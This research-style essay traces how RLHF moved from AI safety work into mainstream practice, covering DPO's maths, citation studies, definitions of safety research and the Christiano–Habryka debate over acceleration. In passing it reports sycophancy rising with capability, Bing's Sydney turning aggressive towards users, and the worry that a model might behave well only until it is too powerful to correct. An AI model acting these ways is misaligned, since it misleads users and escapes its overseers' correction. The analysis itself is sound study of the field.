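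Correcting for the growth in language-model papers can also hide part of RLHF's influence. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and ChatGPT brought many researchers to language models. If RLHF helped make ChatGPT popular, it caused some of that growth. Leaving the counts uncorrected would attribute the whole boom to RLHF, so a fair estimate of its own rise lies somewhere between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

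### Safety proposals that had no product

Debate and amplification are useful comparisons for RLHF because some of the same people proposed them for similar reasons. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper and both 2018 proposals.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. The hope was that a judge who couldn't find the right answer alone could still recognise the better argument. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels to reveal. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. For years, work on both ideas consisted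 mostly of theory and toy problems, and no popular product depended on either.

The best test would compare yearly citation counts for these two papers and the 2017 paper, all taken from one database on the same day. If the 2017 paper pulled ahead only after 2022, commercial use would be a likely cause. If it was already far ahead by 2020, a better explanation would be that it was published at a leading conference and reported results on games and robot tasks that other researchers already used. But a lead that began only after 2022 could also have a technical cause. RLHF worked with the language models of 2022, whereas debate needs models that can argue well about questions their judges find hard, and researchers might have neglected debate for that reason alone.

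The keyword counts allow a rougher comparison with interpretability, which many safety researchers study and few commercial products depend on. The same project searched for "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" (a tool for finding concepts inside a model) and "probing". It found 69 preprints in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. An earlier version of the search also included the word "interpretability" by itself, and its count was several times higher because it picked up so much general machine learning research.

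Interpretability papers grew 9.5-fold over the four years, close to the 11-fold growth in papers with safety phrases. The timing also differed from that of RLHF. In 2023, interpretability papers grew 1.5-fold and RLHF papers 6.4-fold. In 2025, interpretability papers grew faster, 2.6-fold compared with 1.8-fold for RLHF. A general rise in concern about AI safety after ChatGPT should have increased work on both subjects in 2023. The much larger increase for RLHF fits better with researchers adopting a method that ChatGPT's success had just shown to be useful.

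## Who took the method up, and did they still treat it as safety research?

Many of the researchers who took up preference training after ChatGPT used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method introduced in 2023. Rafael Rafailov and his five co-authors developed it at Stanford University, not on a company's safety team, and argued for it mostly on practical grounds.

### How DPO does without a reward model

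In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the language model has to keep generating new responses for the reward model to score. Developers also need a copy of the starting model to calculate the penalty when the language model drifts from it.

The shortcut in *Direct Preference Optimization* depends on an exact formula for the policy that best balances expected reward against that penalty:

π*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

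Here π*(y) is the probability that the best policy gives to response y, and π_start, r and β are defined as before. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, β is 0.1, and one response has a reward 0.2 higher. The best policy makes that response exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean adding up a term for every response the model could possibly write, so the formula is of little direct use for a language model. When Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward, Z became the constant C, which cancels for two responses to the same prompt. This leaves a training penalty, or loss, that anyone can calculate for a single comparison:

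loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π_start(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_start(y_l)] )

In this formula, y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. π is the language model in training, π_start is the fixed starting model, and β controls the penalty for moving away from π_start. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons.

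At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. In the earlier example, where the preferred response became ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49. If the two probabilities had changed by the same factors in the opposite direction, the loss would be 0.95.

Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and is weighted by how wrong the model is. In the example, the weight is 0.39 when the model ranks the responses correctly and 0.61 when it ranks them incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

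They also proved that, under mild assumptions, this shortcut loses nothing. Any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry formula has an equivalent that can be written as a ratio between two language models. The two differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result. DPO still fits a reward to people's choices, but the language model itself replaces the separate reward model.

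### Why smaller groups could use it

DPO needs only the model being trained and the fixed starting model, and training doesn't require generating any text. A group can also train on comparisons that somebody else collected, as Rafailov and colleagues did in two of their three experiments. They used comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had gathered at OpenAI for summaries, and a public set of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic for dialogue. A university group could therefore work on preference training without hiring labellers, partly because teams with safety aims had released their data.

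In the remaining experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier supplied the preferences, so the true reward was known. DPO earned the highest reward at every distance from the starting model, beating even a version of PPO trained on the true reward.

"Direct Preference Optimization" compared DPO with PPO on Reddit summaries, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and the PPO model's 57% of the time at its best setting. When people compared the two models directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%.

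The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence. Rafailov and colleagues tried an existing PPO model but could not find a setting at which it beat the base model, so they compared DPO with a method that generates 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well with much less computation. This shows that DPO was competitive and convenient for models of up to 6 billion parameters, but a company with a well-tuned PPO system and a model thirty times larger could not assume the same result.

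Basic DPO also lacks a protection that the 2017 method had, which was to keep asking people for new comparisons throughout training. It trains on a fixed set instead. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in their dialogue training and asked whether it was a form of over-optimisation, but left the question open.

Other researchers used DPO despite these limits. Lambert describes open models adopting it in late 2023, which fits with the fact that the method needs little compute. By March 2025 there was enough research on DPO to fill a survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which has well over 200 references. It lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's advantages over RLHF, much as Rafailov and colleagues had.

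### Preference training beside answers a program can check

By October 2025, people's comparisons were one source of reward among several. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes two popular substitutes for human feedback. A model can judge the output, or a program can compute a verifiable reward by checking the answer. For example, the program might give 1 if the final number in a maths solution matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.

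A verifiable reward is much closer to the score in a chess game than to RLHF, because developers can write down the reward function for a maths problem with a known answer. Training this way doesn't require a reward model of human preferences and has no particular connection to the safety argument of 2017.

Gehrmann writes that training on checkable problems can produce reasoning ability and has led to broader generalisation, citing the reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. He concludes that reward models are less central for such problems but not obsolete, since most requests for advice, summaries or conversation have no correct answer for a program to check against. The Gemini 2.5 report supports this, since by Gehrmann's account Google's developers kept using learned reward models after adding new kinds of reward such as rubrics, which are lists of specific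 criteria for a model to score.

The name RLHF was still current in 2026, when Liu, Shi and Sun used it as a title. But much reinforcement learning on language models no longer involves human comparisons, so a paper on such training may have little to do with the 2017 method. Counting such papers as descendants of RLHF exaggerates how widely the method spread.

### What reward-model papers cite

Gehrmann, who works at Bloomberg, also examined which papers reward-model researchers cite. He suspected that these researchers were repeating work on evaluation metrics, the programs that score translations, summaries and other generated text. A reward model and a metric both rate the quality of a text with a number. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation systems on metrics since about 2016, and had seen those systems learn to write garbled text that scored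 well.

Gehrmann used Semantic Scholar, a research database, to select up to 300 papers a year from 2021 to 2025 on each of three topics: reward models, evaluation metrics, and the use of language models as judges. He then retrieved the works they cited, about 10,000 citations per topic per year. He counted a cited work as reward-model research if its title or abstract contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy", as evaluation research if it contained "metric", and as research on language models as judges if it contained "judge".

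Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model research, and fewer than 10% of citations crossed between topics. Reward-model papers mostly cited machine learning venues and cited language research and computer vision much less, counting only cited papers whose field could be identified from their conference or journal. Papers on evaluation spread their citations more evenly.

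He also found that reward-model researchers cite very recent work. In 2025, 62.2% of their citations were to papers less than two years old, and the works they cited were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for works cited in papers on metrics. The 2017 paper was eight years old by then, so a researcher who still cited it was probably crediting it as the origin of the method, which would fit what Lin and colleagues found about ageing papers.

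Gehrmann, for example, fairly credits safety-motivated research in work that has a different purpose. He cites the 2017 paper when he introduces the term RLHF, and again for bringing the idea to games and robotics, without mentioning misalignment either time. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for its account of reward hacking, which he treats as a problem with the quality of generated text.

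Gehrmann warns that the exact percentages depend heavily on the search words. He deliberately included general terms such as "policy", which would also match a paper on government policy, at the risk of counting too much. The trends were similar when he used 100 or 200 papers a year instead of 300. A more serious limit is that the categories don't separate safety from other aims. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has "reward hacking" in its abstract, so a citation to it counts as reward-model research, just like a citation to a new training algorithm. His results show that papers on reward models mostly cited one another, but not what the researchers thought their work was for.

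### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They used "safety" to mean mainly the technical problem of making advanced systems behave as intended, and "ethics" to mean matters such as fairness, accountability and present harm to particular groups. RLHF raises questions for both fields, since someone has to decide whose preferences the system should learn.

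They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discard papers whose main topic was neither. This left 6,442 papers:

| Keywords in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

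They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection, and reported that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same community. If authors had chosen coauthors at random from two communities of about this size, the figure would have been close to 50%, so chance doesn't explain the separation.

The divide between safety and ethics research is probably less sharp than the headline suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used both safety and ethics keywords across their papers. The reported percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out these mixed authors or assigned each to the nearer group. They also emphasised that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random,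 so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from a divide.

They also measured the share of author pairs connected by at most five links. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each community, and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

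Roytburg and Miller, citing a 2019 review by Tahamtan and Bornmann, chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence. That suits their question, but co-authorship shows little about who used RLHF, because people can adopt a method without writing a paper with its inventors. They also had no category for capabilities research. But their keyword list, which another safety specialist checked, includes "human feedback" among the safety terms, so they still considered the phrase a sign of safety research when they mapped the field in 2025.

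### How to sort the citations by purpose

Neither study sorts citations to the 2017 paper by purpose, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the people who cited it still had safety in mind. A researcher could do this without much difficulty by collecting every paper that cites it in one database on one day, merging duplicate records, and sorting a random sample of perhaps 100 papers from each year since 2018.

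Two people would then read each citing paper and record why it cites the 2017 paper: to credit an origin, describe background, use the method, compare results or criticise. They would separately record whether the citing paper's introduction gives its aim as safety, capability, both or neither. Both records are needed because a safety paper may mention the 2017 paper only in passing, while a paper on computer games may use its whole algorithm.

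*Direct Preference Optimization* shows how the coding would work. Rafailov and colleagues cite the 2017 paper only as background, once as a source for RLHF, once as a general method for learning from preferences, and once as an example of preference-based reinforcement learning. The purpose of their own paper is harder to code. They write in the introduction that choosing a model's behaviour is crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable", but they don't discuss how a system might become dangerous, and their experiments measure quality. One reader might code the aim as capability and another as both capability and safety, so the study would have to report how often the two readers agreed.

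With a sample of 100 citing papers a year, an estimate that 30% have a safety aim would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That sample could show a fall from half of citing papers to under a third, but not a change of a few points. It would also help to classify the papers that cite a 2017 technical paper with no safety motive. If the share with a safety aim rose there too, the cause would be a change in the whole field.

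### What counts as safety research

Without such a study, the best available evidence comes from attempts to count safety papers, which use definitions that classify RLHF quite differently.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted online in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety (misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class, then divided them among 17 subjects. The two largest were interpretability, with 657 papers, and "alignment training", with 457.

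An RLHF paper fits naturally under alignment training, but it can go there only if the language model has already classed it as safety. Each paper gets a single class, so one that uses DPO to improve a chatbot's answers could be classed as either safety or general capabilities. Few titles and abstracts contain enough information about motive to decide between them. The abstract of *Direct Preference Optimization* uses the phrase "align with human preferences", which means roughly that people like the answers. A classifier that treats the word "align" as a sign of safety would class many papers as safety even though their authors were thinking only about quality.

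The keyword search for RLHF and related terms found 3,130 preprints from 2021 to 2025, while the language model classed 457 conference papers as alignment training. If the three conferences accepted more than about 15% of the preprints, which is plausible for conferences this large, some of the accepted papers must have been assigned to other subjects or other classes. The language model therefore probably treated a good part of RLHF research as something other than alignment training, although one would have to match the two lists of papers to be sure.

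The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, defines safety research much more broadly. According to its *How we define AI safety tools*, such research aims to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes explainability, bias and robustness, most of which the conference study puts in other classes. The definition also explicitly covers alignment with human values and intentions, and reward specification, meaning ways to get a system to pursue goals that are hard to write down, which is close to a description of the 2017 paper.

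ETO's definition also covers only papers whose main subject is safety, so a few sentences about misalignment in an introduction are not enough. A paper is less likely to qualify if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value, as a large share of papers proposing new DPO variants do. ETO also leaves out research agendas, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the 2018 plan by members of the original team, does not count as safety research under its definition.

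A third rule comes from the database of safety research that Riedel and Deibel released in 2020. In a comment on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of its compilers judged some borderline papers by asking whether they would still exist in a world where nobody was worried about the safety of very powerful AI. If so, the compiler was inclined to leave them out. Applied by hand to four papers, these rules and the authors' stated aims give different answers:

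| Paper | Did its authors state a safety aim? | Does it fit ETO's written definition? | Would it exist without safety motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Yes | Probably, as reward specification | Unclear |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) | Yes | No, as a research agenda | Probably not |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Probably, as alignment with intentions | Unclear |
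| *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) | Barely | Unclear | Probably |

ETO's definition supports the claim that RLHF remained safety research, while the compiler's supports the claim that it became ordinary engineering. Neither definition is wrong, but a figure for how much of the literature is safety research means little without the rule used to classify the papers.

The choice also affects estimates of the whole field's size. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, while the conference study found only 215 from 2019 to 2023. Most of this gap comes from coverage, because ETO searches a large collection of journals, conferences and preprints. Safety articles made up about 2% of the papers ETO searched and about 0.9% of those the conference study searched. The subjects differ more than these shares do. ETO's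 *The state of global AI safety research* names data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as prominent clusters, but not learning from human feedback.

ETO calls its figures estimates, partly because a program applies the definition. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and the program learned from rules based on keywords, year of publication and other clues. If the program is more likely to classify recent articles as safety research because of their date, some of the growth in ETO's figures may come from that.

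### Did RLHF leave safety research because it had won?

The person who compiled the keyword counts argued that RLHF disappeared from safety conversations because it had become the standard way to finish training a commercial language model and part of mainstream machine learning. On this account, researchers kept publishing papers on it, but as work on shared infrastructure rather than a separate safety topic.

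There is good evidence that RLHF became mainstream. Stanford researchers with mainly practical aims developed its most popular substitute. Papers on reward models mostly cite machine learning venues and one another, and Google was still using learned reward models in 2025.

The claim that the method left safety research is much weaker. Alignment training is the second largest of the 17 safety subjects in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, with about a fifth of the papers. Roytburg and Miller listed human feedback as a safety term, and ETO's definition is broad enough to include it. All three are judgements by people mapping the field. They show that observers of safety research still counted the subject, but they don't prove that the people writing the papers cared about safety.

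The compiler's own evidence for the disappearance is thin. It is a table of 323 events in the history of AI safety, with no entry for reward modelling after 2017. The table omits OpenAI's language papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022, which all gave safety reasons for their work. Their absence reflects how the compiler chose events more than what safety researchers were discussing, and the compiler warns that the number of events depends on how much was recorded.

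The mix of people doing the work did change. The conference study searched its safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. It found such a link in 5 of 9 papers in 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers whose text it could retrieve (about 16%) in 2026. The 2019 sample is tiny, and the search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but neither problem comes close to explaining the difference. The figures cover all safety subjects, not only alignment training. If preference research followed the same pattern, most of the people working on it by 2026 had no visible tie to the organisations that had promoted it, even when their papers still counted as safety research.

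The compiler's suggestion that safety researchers talked less about RLHF because it had become everyone's job is harder to test. They may instead have found newer subjects more urgent, or discussed RLHF as much as before while the rest of the field grew. The compiler acknowledges that such causal explanations are interpretation. Classifying the citing papers by aim and year would help to distinguish the possibilities. If the number with a safety aim held steady while the total rose sharply, other researchers had joined in, but if that number fell, safety researchers had moved on.

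## Did the safety work speed up AI capabilities?

People who credit or blame safety researchers for the AI boom often run three claims together:

- Capabilities researchers used RLHF.
- RLHF made AI systems more capable or more useful.
- Without the safety researchers, this would have happened later.

Someone can accept that RLHF improved ChatGPT and still believe that OpenAI would have released it just as early without ever having a safety team.

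Citations can help show only whether later AI work used RLHF, and it clearly did. Stanford researchers with practical aims built on the method, and Google trained its Gemini models with learned rewards. Testing whether RLHF improved these systems requires experiments that train the same model with and without it. Nobody can rerun the years from 2017 to 2022 without the safety teams, so the claim that their work sped up AI capabilities depends on a reasoned guess about what would otherwise have happened.

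### Capable or useful?

RLHF seems to make language models more useful mostly by getting them to use abilities they already have. For example, a model may have learned enough from its training text to summarise a contract, but still answer a request for a summary by writing a second contract. OpenAI used less than 2% as much computing to fine-tune InstructGPT as to train GPT-3, and labellers strongly preferred the result even though its scores on several standard tests fell. Anthropic's larger models did better on some tests after RLHF. That could be a real gain in ability, or the models may have become better at giving answers in the form the tests required.

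An early online note, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, predicted that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because a model with about a hundred times fewer parameters had performed as well as GPT-3. The claim of equal performance is too strong if it refers to ability. Labellers had compared answers to customers' prompts, and their preference doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. But the prediction made commercial sense, because a company that can please its customers with a much smaller model saves a lot of money on running it.

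There is therefore good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but little that it improved their underlying capabilities. Usefulness can still lead to more capable models indirectly, because a product that people like brings in revenue and investment, which the company spends on larger models. Most of the debate about RLHF and AI progress has focused on this indirect route.

### Do alignment scores measure anything besides ability?

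In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues studied the link between alignment and capability by comparing test scores across models. They collected the scores of 26 language models tuned for chat on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. The scores ranged from −7.56 for a model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for one of the largest open models of the time.

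They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. They also did the same calculation with the computing power used in training, where they had estimates of it.

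| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model judges the answers good | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the answers in blind votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

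For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench resembles a test of general ability and Chatbot Arena comes close, although Ren and colleagues classed both as tests of alignment with human preferences. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better preference score and call it progress on safety.

By contrast, the more capable models were more sycophantic. Preference training may contribute, since people may reward answers that agree with them. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, −65.6%, in base models, which had not gone through chat tuning.

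*Safetywashing* also describes verbal arguments on both sides. One is that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model on their preferences amounts to training it to be smarter. Another is that alignment concerns how easily people can direct a system, which is separate from what it can do. Ren and colleagues distrusted such arguments and wanted measurements instead.

But their measurements don't settle whether RLHF raises capability. A correlation across models of very different sizes mostly reflects that larger models give better answers. It doesn't show what happens to one model when its developers add RLHF. With InstructGPT, preference and capability scores moved in opposite directions. The study is strong evidence that a better preference score doesn't prove an AI is safer, but only weak evidence that work on preferences speeds up AI.

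### Why Christiano worked on it

Paul Christiano defended the work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, in a forum post called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it to take actions that people rated highly. People, perhaps with AI assistance, would rate actions by how much they expected to like the consequences. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people often can't judge consequences and a system might behave well only until it was too powerful for anyone to correct.

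Paul Christiano built a simple version of RLHF for two reasons. First, he hoped a working version would get people to study and fix its failures. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on anything as expensive as human judgement, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. Second, more ambitious proposals, such as amplification, also required a system to learn from expensive feedback, so nobody could try them until the basic method existed.

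The post adds history that the papers leave out. Christiano had considered using only feedback from a program, until Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford tried the method on an older type of language model, but the results were too poor to pursue. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language in the first half of 2018, but the team took until 2019. By the end of the second summarisation project he considered the method "production-ready", and some members of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products.

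In this case, the spillover began with the safety team, not with capabilities researchers borrowing from a safety paper. The team itself did most of the work of turning the method into a product.

### Why he thinks the acceleration was small

Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He expected it to matter more later, but by then others would have had strong reasons to develop it. He also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so one should expect their accidental contribution to progress to be small unless the details of a case show otherwise.

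He added that faster investment later would make up for part of any delay. If AI systems had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, then invested faster once they noticed what the systems could do. He thought it much better for the first training run of a transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because low spending leaves room for a sudden increase. He compared holding back RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

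In a footnote added long after publication, he made what he called wild guesses about the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He thought it probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his own work, not the whole research programme.

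One commenter argued that Christiano's work did no good if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that he was responsible for the harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters a lot, and is the main effect of most science and engineering. He is right that work can have an effect even if someone else would eventually have done it. But by this reasoning, the benefit and the harm both come from developing RLHF sooner. If safety researchers gained a year to study its failures, companies may also have gained up to a year to sell products that use it.

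Christiano did not claim that all work on RLHF helps. He rejected what he called "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'", and wanted each project to come with an argument that it addressed an important failure. He was keen on work in which:

- failures are rare but very costly, or researchers can't train on examples from real use
- people can't easily judge the answers and have no other way to check them
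- a model seems to know something it isn't telling its users
- researchers deliberately create small, observable cases of deceptive behaviour

A new training algorithm that only gets a few more votes on Chatbot Arena would not count as a contribution to safety by this standard. The figures in *Safetywashing* give a practical reason for the same caution, since a larger model would get those votes too.

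### The ten-billion-dollar reply

The most sustained objection in the comments came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, one of the forums that carried the post. He was baffled that Christiano could call RLHF unimportant just after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

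Habryka also denied that somebody else would soon have done the same. He argued that a long time had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and that no other capabilities lab had set up RLHF, setting aside Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Though he said he might be misremembering, he recalled Christiano once arguing that a lack of RLHF was unlikely to be holding back commercial AI, because capabilities researchers would otherwise have been working on it.

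Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users and had made it easy to try. The public had also not noticed how much language models had improved, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

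Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have chosen not to work on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

They then tried to put numbers on the disagreement. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that such a total could vary by about half depending on circumstances, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion, of which $10 billion is between 8% and 20%. He thought this a reasonable share for the most successful AI product ever released. (Microsoft's own $10 billion investment in OpenAI is a different sum. Habryka expected most of the increase to be inside Google and across the rest of the industry.)

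Christiano had first objected that giving every important cause so much credit would add up to far more than there was to explain. He later corrected himself, noting that the squares of independent effects add up, so a hundred causes worth $10 billion each produce a typical variation of only $100 billion. Once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

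| Who estimated it | Supposed cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in investment for one year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

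Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the money that ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards general AI, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as effective. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which contains Habryka's range, so the multiplier alone could account for the whole difference, but it was a guess and neither of them had data for it.

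Habryka and Christiano disagreed more about RLHF than about ChatGPT. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that it sped up AI capabilities by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same impact without RLHF, which implies a speedup close to zero.

### Which premises can be checked?

Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, from mid-2020 to the end of November 2022, which helps his case. But OpenAI, which had the safety team, was already testing InstructGPT models with customers by early 2021. It was quick to use RLHF in a product, and the long wait was at other companies.

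As evidence of what RLHF added, Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and said the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference between them. Other commenters explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated best, and had trained the newer text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model, as in the InstructGPT paper. Both models therefore learned from people's judgements, so comparing them is a poor test of how well a model would do without human feedback. OpenAI may also have given the newer model better data.

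Ouyang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in 2022. Their labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only to imitate written answers about 73% of the time, and to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those preferences correspond to reward gaps of about 1.0 and 1.7. If the two comparisons fit on one scale, which is a rough assumption, imitation supplied a little over 40% of the improvement over GPT-3 and RLHF supplied the rest. "Nearly as well" therefore overstated how well imitation worked, at least for the models of 2022, but Habryka was also wrong to treat RLHF as almost the only difference.

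Either the interface or a better model could explain why ChatGPT drew so much attention. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive recalls that the model for ChatGPT had been in the company's API for about ten months. Ten months before ChatGPT's release was late January 2022, when InstructGPT became the API's default. If developers had a similar model for most of a year without causing a sensation, the free chat page must have mattered a great deal. Altman was speaking loosely, though, since text-davinci-003 came out only days before ChatGPT, and one commenter who had tried both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. The two explanations may also depend on each other, since a company will hesitate to open a chat page to everyone if its model often says something offensive.

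Metacast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a podcast listing, describes Schulman as having "led ChatGPT creation", which supports Christiano's premise about the team. Schulman had also led the development of PPO, so he had the skills regardless of what the safety team did. But his colleagues at OpenAI had already shown that RLHF worked on language, so his success with it can't show that he would have invented it.

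In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, nicknamed Sydney, which soon began behaving aggressively towards users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka treated this as a natural experiment and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. But Branwen's guess may have been wrong, and other factors could explain Sydney's behaviour. Sydney could search the web, which gave users extra ways to provoke it. Another commenter noted that it repeated itself in ways that better models trained without RLHF did not, a sign that Microsoft had simply done the training badly.

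Another comment offered what may be the best reading of this evidence, which is that imitation and RLHF might produce good answers of similar quality, while RLHF does much more to prevent bad ones. The difference would then look modest in average scores on ordinary tests but large to a company worried about its reputation.

### Would someone else have done it?

The older academic work suggests that RLHF would very likely have been developed eventually without the safety work. Academics were training agents on people's comparisons by 2011, and by 2019 several groups outside the safety teams were training language systems on people's judgements. The methods RLHF needed were all available, and people with ordinary practical aims were combining them.

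Christiano agreed in a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said he "pretty much" thought RLHF would happen at some point, and that his part was therefore "mostly a case of acceleration". It is still unclear how much sooner RLHF arrived because of his work.

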